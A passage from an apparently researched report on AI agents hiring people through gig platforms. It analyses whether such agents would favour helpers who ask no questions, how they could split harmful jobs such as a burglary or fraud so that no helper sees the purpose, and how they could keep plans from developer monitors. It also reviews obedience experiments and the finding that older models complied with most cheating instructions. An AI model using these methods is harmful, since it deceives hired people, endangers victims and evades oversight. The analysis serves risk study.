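Whether the share of compliant helpers rises or falls depends entirely on how often the agent invites back each group. If questions prevent failed jobs, the agent might invite back 90% of the helpers who ask questions and 60% of the compliant ones. If no new helpers replace those who are dropped, the compliant share then falls to about 16% after five rounds.

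| Share of compliant helpers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant helpers rehired more, no replacements | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Compliant helpers rehired more, with replacements | 60% | 67% | 72% | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Questioners rehired more, no replacements | 60% | 50% | 40% | 31% | 23% | 16% |

The example assumes that workers don't change their behaviour. But somebody who loses a regular client after asking a question may not ask the next one, so compliance could rise without anyone leaving the list. The example also assumes that a client keeps rehiring the same workers. On RentAHuman, where few registered workers have done even one job, five rounds with the same client would be exceptional. Rehiring probably matters more on freelance sites, where a client may hire the same person for years.

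The contents of a worker's record affect how much it distorts the agent's choice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses a permanent ledger of completed tasks and warns that workers could inflate their standing by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. It suggests alternatives such as credentials for particular skills, or scores for how someone works as well as for the result. It also calls for market audits to distinguish a worker's failure from a malicious instruction, which ordinary ratings cannot do.

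### Training that rewards finished tasks

Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward is for finishing, and the model can finish some tasks only by hiring people, real or simulated, training would strengthen any habit that led to a finished task. These habits could include whom the model picked, how much it told them and what it did when they hesitated. This could happen without the model ever reasoning about compliance. It is plausible because models in some training experiments have learned to target susceptible users.

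It is uncertain whether rewarding results discourages questions in general. *SpeakRL* (2025) says clarifying questions can correct errors early, but that it is unclear whether simple rewards for outcomes can teach a model to ask them consistently. Its method adds rewards for when to ask and what to ask. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored AI assistants on whether they asked clarifying questions when they should have. The average was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%, so training evidently need not eliminate questions.

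These results concern questions that a model asks its user. They don't show how it would treat questions from someone it had hired.

A model trained to be honest may treat a helper's questions as useful, because they let it correct misunderstandings and it has nothing to hide on an ordinary errand. It may also have learned to value people's freedom to refuse, perhaps from a document such as Claude's constitution. The fifth premise would be false for such a model, because its objective would give some weight to being questioned.

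But honesty governs what an agent tells people and puts few limits on whom the agent hires. An honest agent could answer an applicant's questions truthfully and then choose someone else because the conversation took too long. The objection succeeds only if the agent gives enough weight to the check those questions provide to accept a slower job or a refusal.

Such values can also weaken under pressure from a principal. *HireWatch* (2026) tested how well 18 language models followed US employment law in hiring decisions, and gave the same task to human HR professionals. A company policy memo raised the professionals' non-compliance score from 1.2% to 11.6%. With the same memo, nine of the models scored higher than the professionals, six of them above 20%. A strong instruction to obey the law brought the professionals back down to 1.9%. If a memo can override legal rules that models know well,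 a principal's request for people who will "just get on with it" could probably outweigh a mild preference for helpers who ask questions.

### Competition between platforms

Finally, an agent could favour helpers who do not ask questions through its choice of marketplace, without judging any individual helper. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a platform provides from a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for its user across many sites. A bring-your-own agent can compare platforms and switch between them easily. If it goes wherever tasks finish soonest, it will tend to leave a site that makes requesters state a purpose, gives workers time to ask about it or delays a job after a report. The sites it uses instead would have fewer such rules, and their workers would have fewer chances to object.

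A platform could also attract agents by making refusal expensive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes an arrangement in which someone who abandons a task may have to pay the difference if the replacement charges more. This is a reasonable way to discourage unreliable contractors, but if it were applied to people with no exception for harmful tasks, a cleaner who refused to copy a tenant's papers could have to pay for refusing.

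Platforms need workers too, and many requesters would pay for a site with less fraud and fewer failed jobs. A site that became known for helping burglars would also have trouble with the police and its payment company. These pressures discourage platforms from competing by lowering their standards, but workers have little bargaining power where many people compete for each job, and losing a few who dislike the rules costs a platform less than losing a busy agent.

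The risk that agents will choose platforms for their weak rules is mostly a concern for the future, because RentAHuman has hardly any direct rivals at present. However, agents can already use older sites such as Mechanical Turk, and no common standard stops them from picking the least strict. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking human work across institutions. It recommends treating human involvement as "a control channel with its own failure modes", and a market that rewards workers who ask the fewest questions would be one such failure.

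### How to tell selection from indifference

Most of the people an agent hires may never ask questions because most applicants never do. If 60% of applicants and 60% of the people hired never ask questions, the agent is selecting neither for nor against the trait. Selection would appear as a gap between the two figures. If the true share among those hired were 70%, a researcher would need about 180 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

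A controlled test would give better evidence. Researchers could offer an agent pairs of applicants with the same price, skills and ratings. In each pair, one applicant would have asked what an earlier task was for. The researchers would have to randomise the order, because *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that a product's position could greatly change its chances of being chosen, in ways that differed between models. *PriceBench* also treats order effects as something to rule out before identifying a model's preferences.

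If the agent chose the questioner less often, the researchers could repeat the test with every application arriving at the same moment. If it still chose the questioner less often, that would suggest it treats the question itself as a bad sign; otherwise, the result would point to speed as the cause. Either cause would create selection pressure against helpers who ask questions, but a platform could remove the effect of speed by delivering all applications together.

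The other channels need different comparisons. Comparing applicants with hires won't show whether a task's wording puts off people with doubts, because those people never apply. Researchers would have to post the same task in two versions and see who responds to each. For rehiring, they could compare people who did equally good work, some of whom asked a question along the way. They could test the effect of training by comparing the same model's choices before and after it was trained with rewards for finished tasks. For platforms, they could check whether agents start hiring elsewhere after a site gives its workers more time to ask questions.

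A preference that changes with the task would be the most revealing evidence. An agent that weighs benefits and drawbacks as the model assumes should readily hire helpers who ask questions when the errand is honest, and avoid them when the true purpose would put people off. If it avoids them equally in both cases, it is probably reacting to delay or to some general bias. If it hires them equally in both, it is indifferent to whether helpers ask questions.

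## Dividing a job so that no helper sees its purpose

An agent with a harmful job can divide it among several helpers so that none of them sees the whole, which is called task splitting. The agent then doesn't have to look for people who keep quiet. In the planned burglary, one person could photograph the staff entrance, another could hire a van and a third could rent a storage unit. Even if all three were careful people with savings and a friend in the police, none of them would see anything to object to.

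Splitting a job also suits an agent that won't lie. Each listing can describe its errand truthfully, and leaving out the purpose looks normal on a site like RentAHuman. The agent has a problem only if somebody asks what the errand is for.

Choosing compliant helpers makes little difference when a job is well split. If the person renting the van has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, replacing them with someone who never would lowers the overall chance of an alarm by at most one percentage point.

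But splitting a job also brings in more people who could notice something wrong. Suppose a single helper who saw the whole job would raise an alarm half the time. Dividing the job among ten people lowers the overall risk of an alarm only if each has less than about a 6.7% chance of raising one. If each has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one alarm is 18%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 65%, which is higher than the risk with one helper. This calculation assumes that the helpers act independently, which is more plausible when each has a different errand than when they all share a cover story.

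Most divided work is harmless, so the harmful kind is hard to notice. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account, apparently run from inside a code editor, that had posted seven software and design jobs. Someone hired for one part of a project like that has no reason to be suspicious.

### Parts that are hard to disguise

Hiring a van for a burglary looks like hiring a van for anything else, but a person who breaks into a warehouse at night knows they are committing a crime. The helper's character therefore matters a great deal for the break-in.

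Suppose a plan has nine innocent-looking parts, each with a 1% chance of raising an alarm, and one obvious part with a 50% chance. The chance of at least one alarm is about 54%. If the agent hires more compliant people for the nine innocent-looking parts and cuts the risk of each to 0.1%, the total falls only to 50%. If it instead hires one compliant person for the obvious part and cuts that risk to 5%, the total falls to 13%. An agent that splits its work would therefore need to be selective about very few people.

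An agent may not need to be selective about whom it hires if its user will do the part that reveals the job's purpose. In a bank robbery that Krook imagines, hired people rent and drive the van and teach the necessary skills, but the user robs the bank. An agent acting without a willing human has to hire someone to do that part too.

Mehta and Deshkumar describe a possible fraud that splits the job between two workers and selects for people who won't ask questions. One worker opens verified accounts, and the other plays the account holder in professional settings. The two never need to meet. The first might think the work was routine administration, but the second must know that they are impersonating someone. RentAHuman already had a listing for the second role. It offered $60 an hour to a native English speaker who would attend job interviews and handle daily team communications under another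 person's profile, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". That wording could put off people with doubts, as the scam emails Herley describes do. A related listing from the same poster still drew 72 applications. Some applicants may not have read it closely, but the poster evidently had plenty of candidates.

### Lawful errands and the innocent agent

Krook compares an AI agent that organises a crime to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. In the paper's main example of splitting a job, a user gets round an agent's safeguards and has it plan an attack. The agent gives lawful, everyday errands to different people, and nobody who had only one errand would learn about the attack.

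English criminal law usually requires both a prohibited act and a guilty mind. A planner who uses an innocent person to commit a crime has the guilty mind but did not perform the act. The planner also cannot easily be an accessory, since an accessory normally helps somebody else who is guilty. The doctrine of the innocent agent therefore treats the planner as the person who committed the crime. If someone hands a courier a bomb, calls it a birthday present, and it kills the recipient, the sender is guilty of murder but the courier is not.

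Strictly, the doctrine concerns whoever performs the criminal act, as Saunders's wife did when she passed on the apple. Most helpers in a split job contribute less directly, such as by buying supplies, and a different rule protects them. Krook cites *Johnson v Youden* (1950), in which Lord Goddard said that a person must know the "essential matters" of an offence before a court can convict them of aiding it.

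In the usual case, the blame then falls on whoever gave the instructions. The doctrine is harder to apply if the instructions came from software. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no mind that could hold criminal intent. Companies don't have minds either, but courts can convict them by attributing a human's intent to the company, which still requires a guilty human.

One answer, which *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes, comes from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. He suggests that the AI program could itself be the innocent agent, with its user or programmer as the perpetrator. In a split job, the user would then be guilty of acting through two innocent intermediaries, the software and the people it hired. This works if the user wanted the crime. If the AI came up with the crime while pursuing a lawful goal, no human intended it, and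 there is no one behind the AI to blame.

Krook rejects punishing the agent as impractical. A penalty on one running copy achieves little if the user can open a new chat, while a penalty on the whole model would also affect copies that had done nothing wrong. O'Keefe et al. (2025) instead argue for designing agents to obey core parts of criminal law, at least in high-stakes settings. Such an agent should refuse to plan an attack, but a user could split the job before the agent sees it.

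Splitting a job to hide its purpose has already worked with an AI agent as the helper. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack roughly thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the attackers pretended to be a security firm doing defensive tests and broke the operation into harmless-looking sub-tasks. Their use of a cover story suggests that splitting alone may not have been enough.

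### Krook's five scenarios

Krook considers who would be criminally liable in five scenarios, mainly under English law. In the first, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people on Fiverr to found the company and organise its meetings. In the second, the user deliberately asks for a crime. In the third, nobody can trace the user, perhaps because they run an open model that requires no account. In the fourth, several users give instructions and none is clearly in charge. In the last, agents recruit other agents, which then hire people, and the separate branches know little about one another, like cells in a terrorist organisation.

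Each scenario has four actors, which gives twenty combinations:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
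| Several agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Criminal liability is clear in only one combination, where the user deliberately has an agent commit a crime. Krook counts ten others in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. These totals match the table if "very unlikely" is treated as no liability.

The "one in twenty" figure is less alarming than it sounds. Five of the nine combinations without liability involve the AI agent, which current law cannot convict in any scenario. The figure also does not measure how often crimes would go unpunished, because a court that convicts the criminal user has dealt with the main culprit even if the other three actors go free. The unknown user escapes because nobody can identify them, as also happens with ordinary burglars.

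The real gap in liability is narrower, and appears when an agent, or a group of agents, commits a crime that no human intended and that the hired people know nothing about. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised a similar concern in July 2025. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes its warning that there may be cases where "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm an AI system causes.

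A speaker quoted in the Law Gazette considers the gap more theoretical than real, because someone always decides to use the AI. But that argument is about negligence in civil law, where a careless user can owe compensation without having meant any harm. Criminal law often requires more than carelessness. Just Security notes that an accomplice must have taken part consciously and culpably.

Krook proposes closing part of the gap with strict liability, which requires no guilty mind, for users and hired people where the risks are common knowledge. Courts might also come to expect hired people to make reasonable checks, for instance before accepting a huge transfer of money from an agent. These measures could make people more careful about suspicious tasks, but they would do little against a well-split job. A person who checked their own errand would find nothing wrong, and strict liability could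 still punish them for something as ordinary as hiring a van.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

Krook warns that when nobody can trace the user, the hired person may be the only one the police can identify, and there may be strong pressure to hold that person responsible. Something similar happened in a murder case that involved no AI.

Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died on 13 February 2017 after an attack with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. Prosecutors accused two women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, of smearing it on his face. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that both women said they had believed they were taking part in a prank for a television show. Prosecutors said four men, whom the women knew by code names, had recruited and trained them. The four men were North Koreans who left Malaysia on the morning of the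 attack.

Some evidence supported the women's story. The lead investigator testified that Aisyah had received 400 ringgit, about $102, for a series of harmless pranks outside a shopping mall the month before, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea Paid Kim Murder Suspect for Pranks, Malaysian Investigator Testifies*. Gulf Times' *Murky details emerge in Kim Jong-nam's murder* reports that defence lawyers said both women had done similar paid pranks at malls and airports. South China Morning Post's *Kim Jong-nam assassination probe slammed as ‘shoddy’ as trial nears end* reports that Aisyah's lawyer also asked why a real assassin would have talked so readily about the pranks to friends and family.

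The judge was not persuaded, and in August 2018 he ruled that the women had to present a defence. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that he inferred an intention to kill because the attack targeted Kim's eyes and the women then hurried to wash their hands. Prosecutors unexpectedly dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019, after lobbying by Indonesia's government. They gave no reason, and DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019) notes that the decision was not an acquittal. Three weeks later Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing injury with a dangerous weapon and was sentenced to three years and four months from the date of her arrest.

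No court decided whether the women were innocent agents. They still spent about two years in custody facing a possible death sentence, while the four men were out of the authorities' reach.

If the women were telling the truth, the case shows that planners can sometimes disguise even the central act of a crime. Most people would worry if asked to rub liquid on a stranger's face, but someone who had already been paid for several harmless pranks might not. By their account, the women carried out the attack without knowing what the liquid was, so the planners had divided the knowledge more than the work. The planners may also have chosen helpers who were easy to deceive. Huong's lawyer called her "naive and gullible" and said that the men had exploited this.

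### What splitting costs an agent

Splitting a job makes more work for whoever is in charge, who has to write each listing, choose the people, check the results and make the parts fit together. Much of this takes an agent little effort. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account connected through MCP that had posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different names. The median pay on the site was $25 per worker, so ten parts might cost about $250. Fitting the parts together is harder, because helpers who don't know the purpose can't correct small mistakes. A helper who hired a van too small for the load, for example, would not know that it mattered.

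Dividing a job also means that the plan can fail if any one helper fails. If each of ten helpers has a 90% chance of doing their part properly, the whole plan has a 35% chance of working. Hiring two people for every part raises the plan's chance to about 90%, provided that their failures are independent, but it doubles the wages and the number of people who might notice something. Two people sent to the same door at the same hour will also meet, and may discuss what they were hired to do. Failure is therefore a serious obstacle to plans that need exact timing, but it matters less when the agent can post a failed errand again the next day. Nobody knows how reliable helpers on RentAHuman are, because requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the places in the February sample.

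Odd errands can attract attention, but this is weak protection on a site where odd jobs are normal. A bigger problem for the agent is that a helper who thinks an errand is innocent has no reason to keep it secret and may tell anyone about it, as Aisyah apparently did. Such helpers may also save their messages and go to the police once they see the news. That risk could deter a human principal who fears prison, but it might not deter an agent acting on its own, and their reports would come too late to stop a plan that takes only an afternoon.

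A platform can see more than any of its workers because it holds all the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar connected listings through shared accounts, similar titles, bursts of posting and the web addresses where workers had to send results. This is a strong safeguard against splitting when an agent posts everything from one account, but a weaker one when the agent uses several accounts and the errands have little in common. Checking listings one at a time is weaker still. The researchers' seven screening rules flagged 52 listings, only one of them wrongly, but 35 fell under a rule about offering many places at low pay, which a poster could avoid by dividing one large listing into several small ones.

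If an agent spreads its errands over several platforms, each platform sees only some of them. There are few other marketplaces for agents, so for now it would have to combine RentAHuman with ordinary sites such as Fiverr or Mechanical Turk, and it would need an account and a way to pay on each. If it used the same card on every site, the card company could see all the payments, but not what the errands were.

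The agent still needs the whole plan to divide it, so a developer who monitors the agent may be able to read the plan even though no helper or platform can. A principal could avoid this by running an open model privately, or by dividing the job among agents from different companies so that no agent sees the whole plan either.

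## What experiments with human employers and hired people show

The argument that AI agents will favour compliant helpers is new, but people have long hired others to do things they would rather not do themselves. Some experiments test whether employers choose somebody who won't object, and others test how often the hired person follows a selfish, dishonest or harmful instruction. Economists call the hired person an "agent", but "delegate" avoids confusion with AI agents.

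### Hiring someone to be selfish

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to share with a second player, who has no say. In three laboratory experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), the first player either repeatedly decided how much to share or hired a delegate to decide. The second player got significantly less when a delegate decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

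The delegates had no special skill, since anyone can keep money back. A principal who would have felt mean about giving nothing could get the same result by hiring a delegate. Because principals hired repeatedly, they could drop a delegate who had been generous with their money, so a delegate who wanted more work had a reason to share less, even if nobody asked them to.

Hamman and colleagues emphasise the wish to avoid responsibility as a reason to delegate. An AI agent may not feel guilt, and if it doesn't, it has no need to hire someone to avoid that feeling. But it could still choose delegates the way human principals do, because it can notice which delegate brings in more money and rehire that one without feeling guilt. An agent trained to care about the recipient might instead keep the generous delegate. The human behind the agent can still feel guilt, and is now two steps away from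 the person who carries out the act.

Delegation does not always make people more selfish. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals choose whether to delegate. Those who did not delegate gave recipients less than the delegates did, likely because people who are comfortable being selfish don't need someone else to do it for them. The effect that Hamman and colleagues found may therefore come mostly from principals with some conscience. If so, it is a poor guide to why an AI agent would hire someone.

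*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of how principals choose. The main task was to report die rolls for money. A report of one earned 1 cent, two earned 2 cents, and so on up to 6 cents, whatever the die had shown. In a supplementary study, principals could look at past reports by human and machine delegates and choose a delegate to report for them. They preferred dishonest delegates of both kinds, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

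This is good evidence that people will use delegates' records to choose dishonest ones when they profit from the dishonesty. It is weaker evidence about gig work, because someone who reports six every time is obviously cheating, while a record of finished errands shows little about whether a courier would object.

### Workers who choose their employers

Employers may not need to select workers if workers sort themselves into jobs. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, used surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative data to study jobs that people regard as immoral. Immoral work paid more in the administrative data, and the experiments showed that the immorality itself could cause the difference. People who were more willing to act immorally minded such employers less, and in the laboratory they were more likely to end up in immoral work.

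An agent could use the same mechanism without knowing anything about its applicants. It would only have to raise the fee until someone accepted, and the people who minded the work least would tend to accept first. If an ordinary errand costs $25 and a dubious version costs $60, the extra $35 would deter a principal who wanted to save money on deliveries, but would hardly matter to one who expected to steal $50,000 of stock.

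Schneider and colleagues attribute these patterns mainly to a desire not to be involved in immoral work, rather than to concern about its consequences. This affects whether a refusal protects anyone, because people who mainly want to avoid involvement have less reason than people worried about the consequences to consider who will take the job instead, or to report it. If most people who refuse have this motive, many will turn down an agent's job but few will report it. The study did not measure reporting, however, so this is an inference from people's motives.

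This kind of sorting requires workers to recognise that a job is immoral. It should be strong for a listing that asks someone to follow a woman home and weak for one that asks for photos of a door. A high fee can also make workers suspicious, such as an offer of $300 to carry a small bag across town.

Szymczak (2026) tested whether delegates look after outsiders when they are free to do so. The delegates received a flat wage under unenforceable contracts, and chose how hard to work and how much to give to or take from a third party. Although principals had set targets with ethical limits, the delegates took from the third party on average. Those with more generous dispositions gave no more than the others.

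That is discouraging, because the contracts gave these delegates unusual freedom to help a stranger. The contract terms influenced the delegates' behaviour even without enforcement, so an honest AI agent could achieve something by stating in a listing what the helper must not do. But an agent with a harmful plan has no reason to write such limits, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that helpers would set them unprompted.

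### What people do when told to cheat

In the main experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people received plainly dishonest instructions. The researchers asked 390 principals to write instructions in ordinary language for reporting ten die rolls. They then recruited 975 people through Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to take part in studies, to carry out the instructions, and gave the same instructions to machine delegates. They did not tell the people or the machines whether a principal had written for a person or a machine.

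Each person worked through four sets of instructions and was paid for one of them. They earned 5 cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted. Under a fully dishonest instruction, the principal wanted a six every time. The ten rolls contained only two sixes, so a delegate who reported them honestly earned 10 cents instead of 50.

People fully complied with about 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, and roughly half the time they refused and reported honestly. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of them, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%.

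A second version used taxes instead of dice. Principals earned money by sorting numbers, and a delegate then declared the income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as tax. Cheating therefore took money from a charity that most participants supported. The working paper by Köbis and colleagues gives the full breakdown:

| Principal's request | Delegate | Honest | Partly cheated | Fully cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
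| Honesty | Human | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Honesty | Machine | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Partial cheating | Human | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Partial cheating | Machine | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Full cheating | Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Full cheating | Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

When asked to cheat fully, people complied completely only 26% of the time, compared with 61% for machines. Both were honest 35% of the time, but many people compromised by hiding only some of the income. Altogether, 65% of the human responses cheated the Red Cross to some degree.

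Whether a compromise protects anyone depends on the task. Hiding only half the income does half the damage, but a person who agrees to photograph a warehouse door on five evenings and turns up on only three may still have given the burglars all they need. For many harmful errands, the rate of outright refusal is therefore more useful. People refused outright about a third of the time in the tax task and half the time in the die-roll task.

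Many people refused even though they lost money by refusing, so a plan that depended on one particular person would often fail. But an agent that can ask someone else would need to approach only two or three people on average at the die-roll rate of full compliance, and about four at the tax rate. With 29 applicants, the median for a RentAHuman listing, it would almost certainly find someone who would comply fully at either rate.

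A plan that needs many helpers is more likely to be exposed, but only if some of those who refuse also report it. Filling ten places would take about 25 people at the die-roll rate and 38 at the tax rate. That would leave 15 to 28 people who had seen a dishonest instruction and not fully complied. If each had a one in twenty chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be between 54% and 76%. Delegates in the experiments had nobody to report to, so the results show whether people refuse, but not whether they would report the instruction.

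The stakes were also tiny. Refusing to misreport the dice cost at most 40 cents, and the expected loss was about 10 cents because only one instruction in four counted for payment. Someone who needs $25 for groceries may find it harder to refuse. But people might refuse more often if someone could be burgled or hurt, which was not a risk here. They might also fear the police, which participants in an authorised experiment had no reason to do. Larger stakes could raise or lower compliance overall, but the difference between people and the machines of the time is too large to dismiss.

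### When the employer does not have to say it

The same research tested whether people's honesty depends on how they give instructions. In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they had to write an explicit rule for each roll, and about 50% when they trained the program by choosing a set of examples. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose complete accuracy. The results were very similar in a second study, in which people could decide whether to use the program.

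Using the dial resembles using an AI agent, because people set a goal and leave the method open. A shopkeeper who would never write "find me someone who won't ask where this stock came from" might be comfortable writing "get this moved by Friday, as cheaply as possible". If the agent then looks for someone who won't ask, the shopkeeper hasn't had to request it. In ordinary hiring, having to tell another person what you want is a small check, and an agent in the middle can remove it.

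Vagueness seems to matter more here than whether the delegate is a machine. When principals wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In the tax task the difference was small. On average, principals wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and people to declare 85.0%.

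An AI agent might also refuse to pass on a dishonest instruction, in which case no helper would see it. The researchers tried six kinds of reminder to make the models refuse. The most effective was an outright ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the principal's message. GPT-4 mostly became honest with any of the six reminders, but the other three models kept cheating in the die-roll task unless they got that ban. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current agents. A more lasting problem is that a principal who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a sentence forbidding it.

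### Orders to hurt someone

Psychologists have studied obedience to harmful orders since the 1960s, when Stanley Milgram told participants to give electric shocks to a man in another room whenever he made a mistake. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. According to The Psychologist, 26 of 40 participants in one version continued to the highest level, two steps beyond a button labelled "Danger: severe shock".

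The well-known 65% obedience rate comes from only one version of Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock. Obedience depended partly on how legitimate, consistent and forceful the experimenter was, and on whether other people pressed the participant to stop. It also depended on how close the participant was to the experimenter and to the person receiving the shocks.

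Ethics rules now prevent a full repeat of Milgram's experiment. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts, when the man first demands to be let out. Burger chose that point because most of Milgram's participants who passed it had gone all the way. About 70% of Burger's participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's version. In a second version, participants first saw someone else refuse, and 63% were still ready to continue. One helper's objection may therefore lead fewer others to object than one would hope.

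Distance can make a person hired online either less or more likely to carry out a harmful instruction. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. An online client is also remote, and it has no laboratory coat or university to give it authority. But participants also found it easier to hurt someone they could not see, and the victim of an online errand is usually far away too. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for gig work. Pay differs as well, because Milgram paid participants for turning up, whatever they did afterwards, while gig workers usually get paid only for finishing.

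### Orders from a machine

A hired person might take an order less seriously because it comes from software. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, tested this by having either a professor or a robot give the orders in a Milgram-style experiment limited to 150 volts. In each group of 20 participants, 90% pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

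With 18 of 20 people obeying, the true rate for either group could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the experiment could have missed quite a large difference between the robot and the professor. Participants also knew they were in a university study and may have trusted the people who set up the robot. A worker on a gig platform may similarly assume that the platform has checked its clients.

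A much larger experiment found that people obeyed a chatbot about as often as a person, although in this case nobody could be hurt. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait for a minus sign to become a plus sign, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20 of a possible $2, but there was no penalty for ignoring it. Among participants told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of those told that another Prolific user had chosen it.

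With so many participants, a true difference of much more than six percentage points is unlikely. The sample is also fairly close to the workforce an AI agent might hire, since Prolific users do small paid tasks online for strangers. Their willingness to follow a pointless rule at their own expense suggests that many helpers would accept an odd instruction from an AI agent without asking why, though it doesn't show that they would harm someone else.

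When participants felt closer to whoever had set the rule, whether a person or ChatGPT, they were more inclined to follow it in line with what they thought others did and approved of. Suri and colleagues did not vary closeness, so the feeling may not have caused the behaviour. If it did, an agent that chatted pleasantly with its helpers could make them somewhat more compliant without paying for it or choosing helpers more carefully.

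People seem to resist an AI's instructions more when they are openly unethical. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. In each, people were less likely to follow such instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. These experiments are stronger evidence than the robot experiment with 40 people, and they are closer to the situation of someone who receives messages from an AI client.

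In experiments with boring work, people also obey human supervisors more than robots. At the University of Manitoba, participants had to rename long lists of computer files while a supervisor urged them to continue. Of those with a human supervisor, 86% kept going until time ran out, compared with 46% of those with a small humanoid robot. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* and again found considerable obedience to a humanoid robot, though less than to a person. These results mainly concern persistence, because participants were asked to continue a dull task, not to do anything wrong.

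The experiments suggest that an AI agent has only a little less authority than a human employer when its request seems harmless, and that the gap is somewhat larger when the request is obviously wrong. An agent with a harmful task therefore has a reason to pose as a person. It might not need to make any effort to do so on RentAHuman, because nearly every listing in the February sample described its poster as human.

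### Recruiters outside the laboratory

People who hire for real abuse have more at stake than a few cents. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) studied more than seven years of data from the freelance site Freelancer.com and posted jobs of their own. The largest categories of abusive work included creating online accounts in bulk, building links on social networks and manipulating websites' search rankings. Buyers advertised these jobs publicly, and workers bid for them.

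A buyer in a market for fake accounts has little need to look for people who ask no questions, because the listing makes the work fairly clear and workers choose whether to bid, which is the kind of sorting Schneider and colleagues describe. But one fake account does little harm, and that harm falls on strangers, so bidders may not be as easy to find for violent work.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, prosecutors in several European countries have linked arson and vandalism to handlers who recruited people online, often over the messaging app Telegram. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young British man in contact with Russia's Wagner Group, organised the attack, and an associate found others to carry it out. A jury convicted three of the men of aggravated arson and acquitted the man who drove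 them there. In May 2024, a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius after he was promised €10,000 and a BMW.

These men knew they were starting fires, but the recruiters could hide from some of them who had ordered the fires and why. In such cases the recruiters seem to have taken willing people who wanted money, without trying hard to find discreet or incurious ones. Court cases are a skewed sample, though, because handlers who chose their helpers carefully would be less likely to appear in them, as would those helpers.

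Like an AI agent, a handler in another country faces little risk from the local police. In Herley's model of scam emails, filtering people out is worthwhile only when dealing with the wrong ones is expensive. If a recruit goes to the police, the handler loses that recruit and perhaps one attack, and can advertise again the next day. An employer who could go to prison has a much stronger reason to look for people who will keep quiet. An AI agent that does not risk punishment might therefore be less selective than a human criminal and hire whoever applies, unless a single report would stop its plan.

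## What system cards, red-team reports and training experiments show

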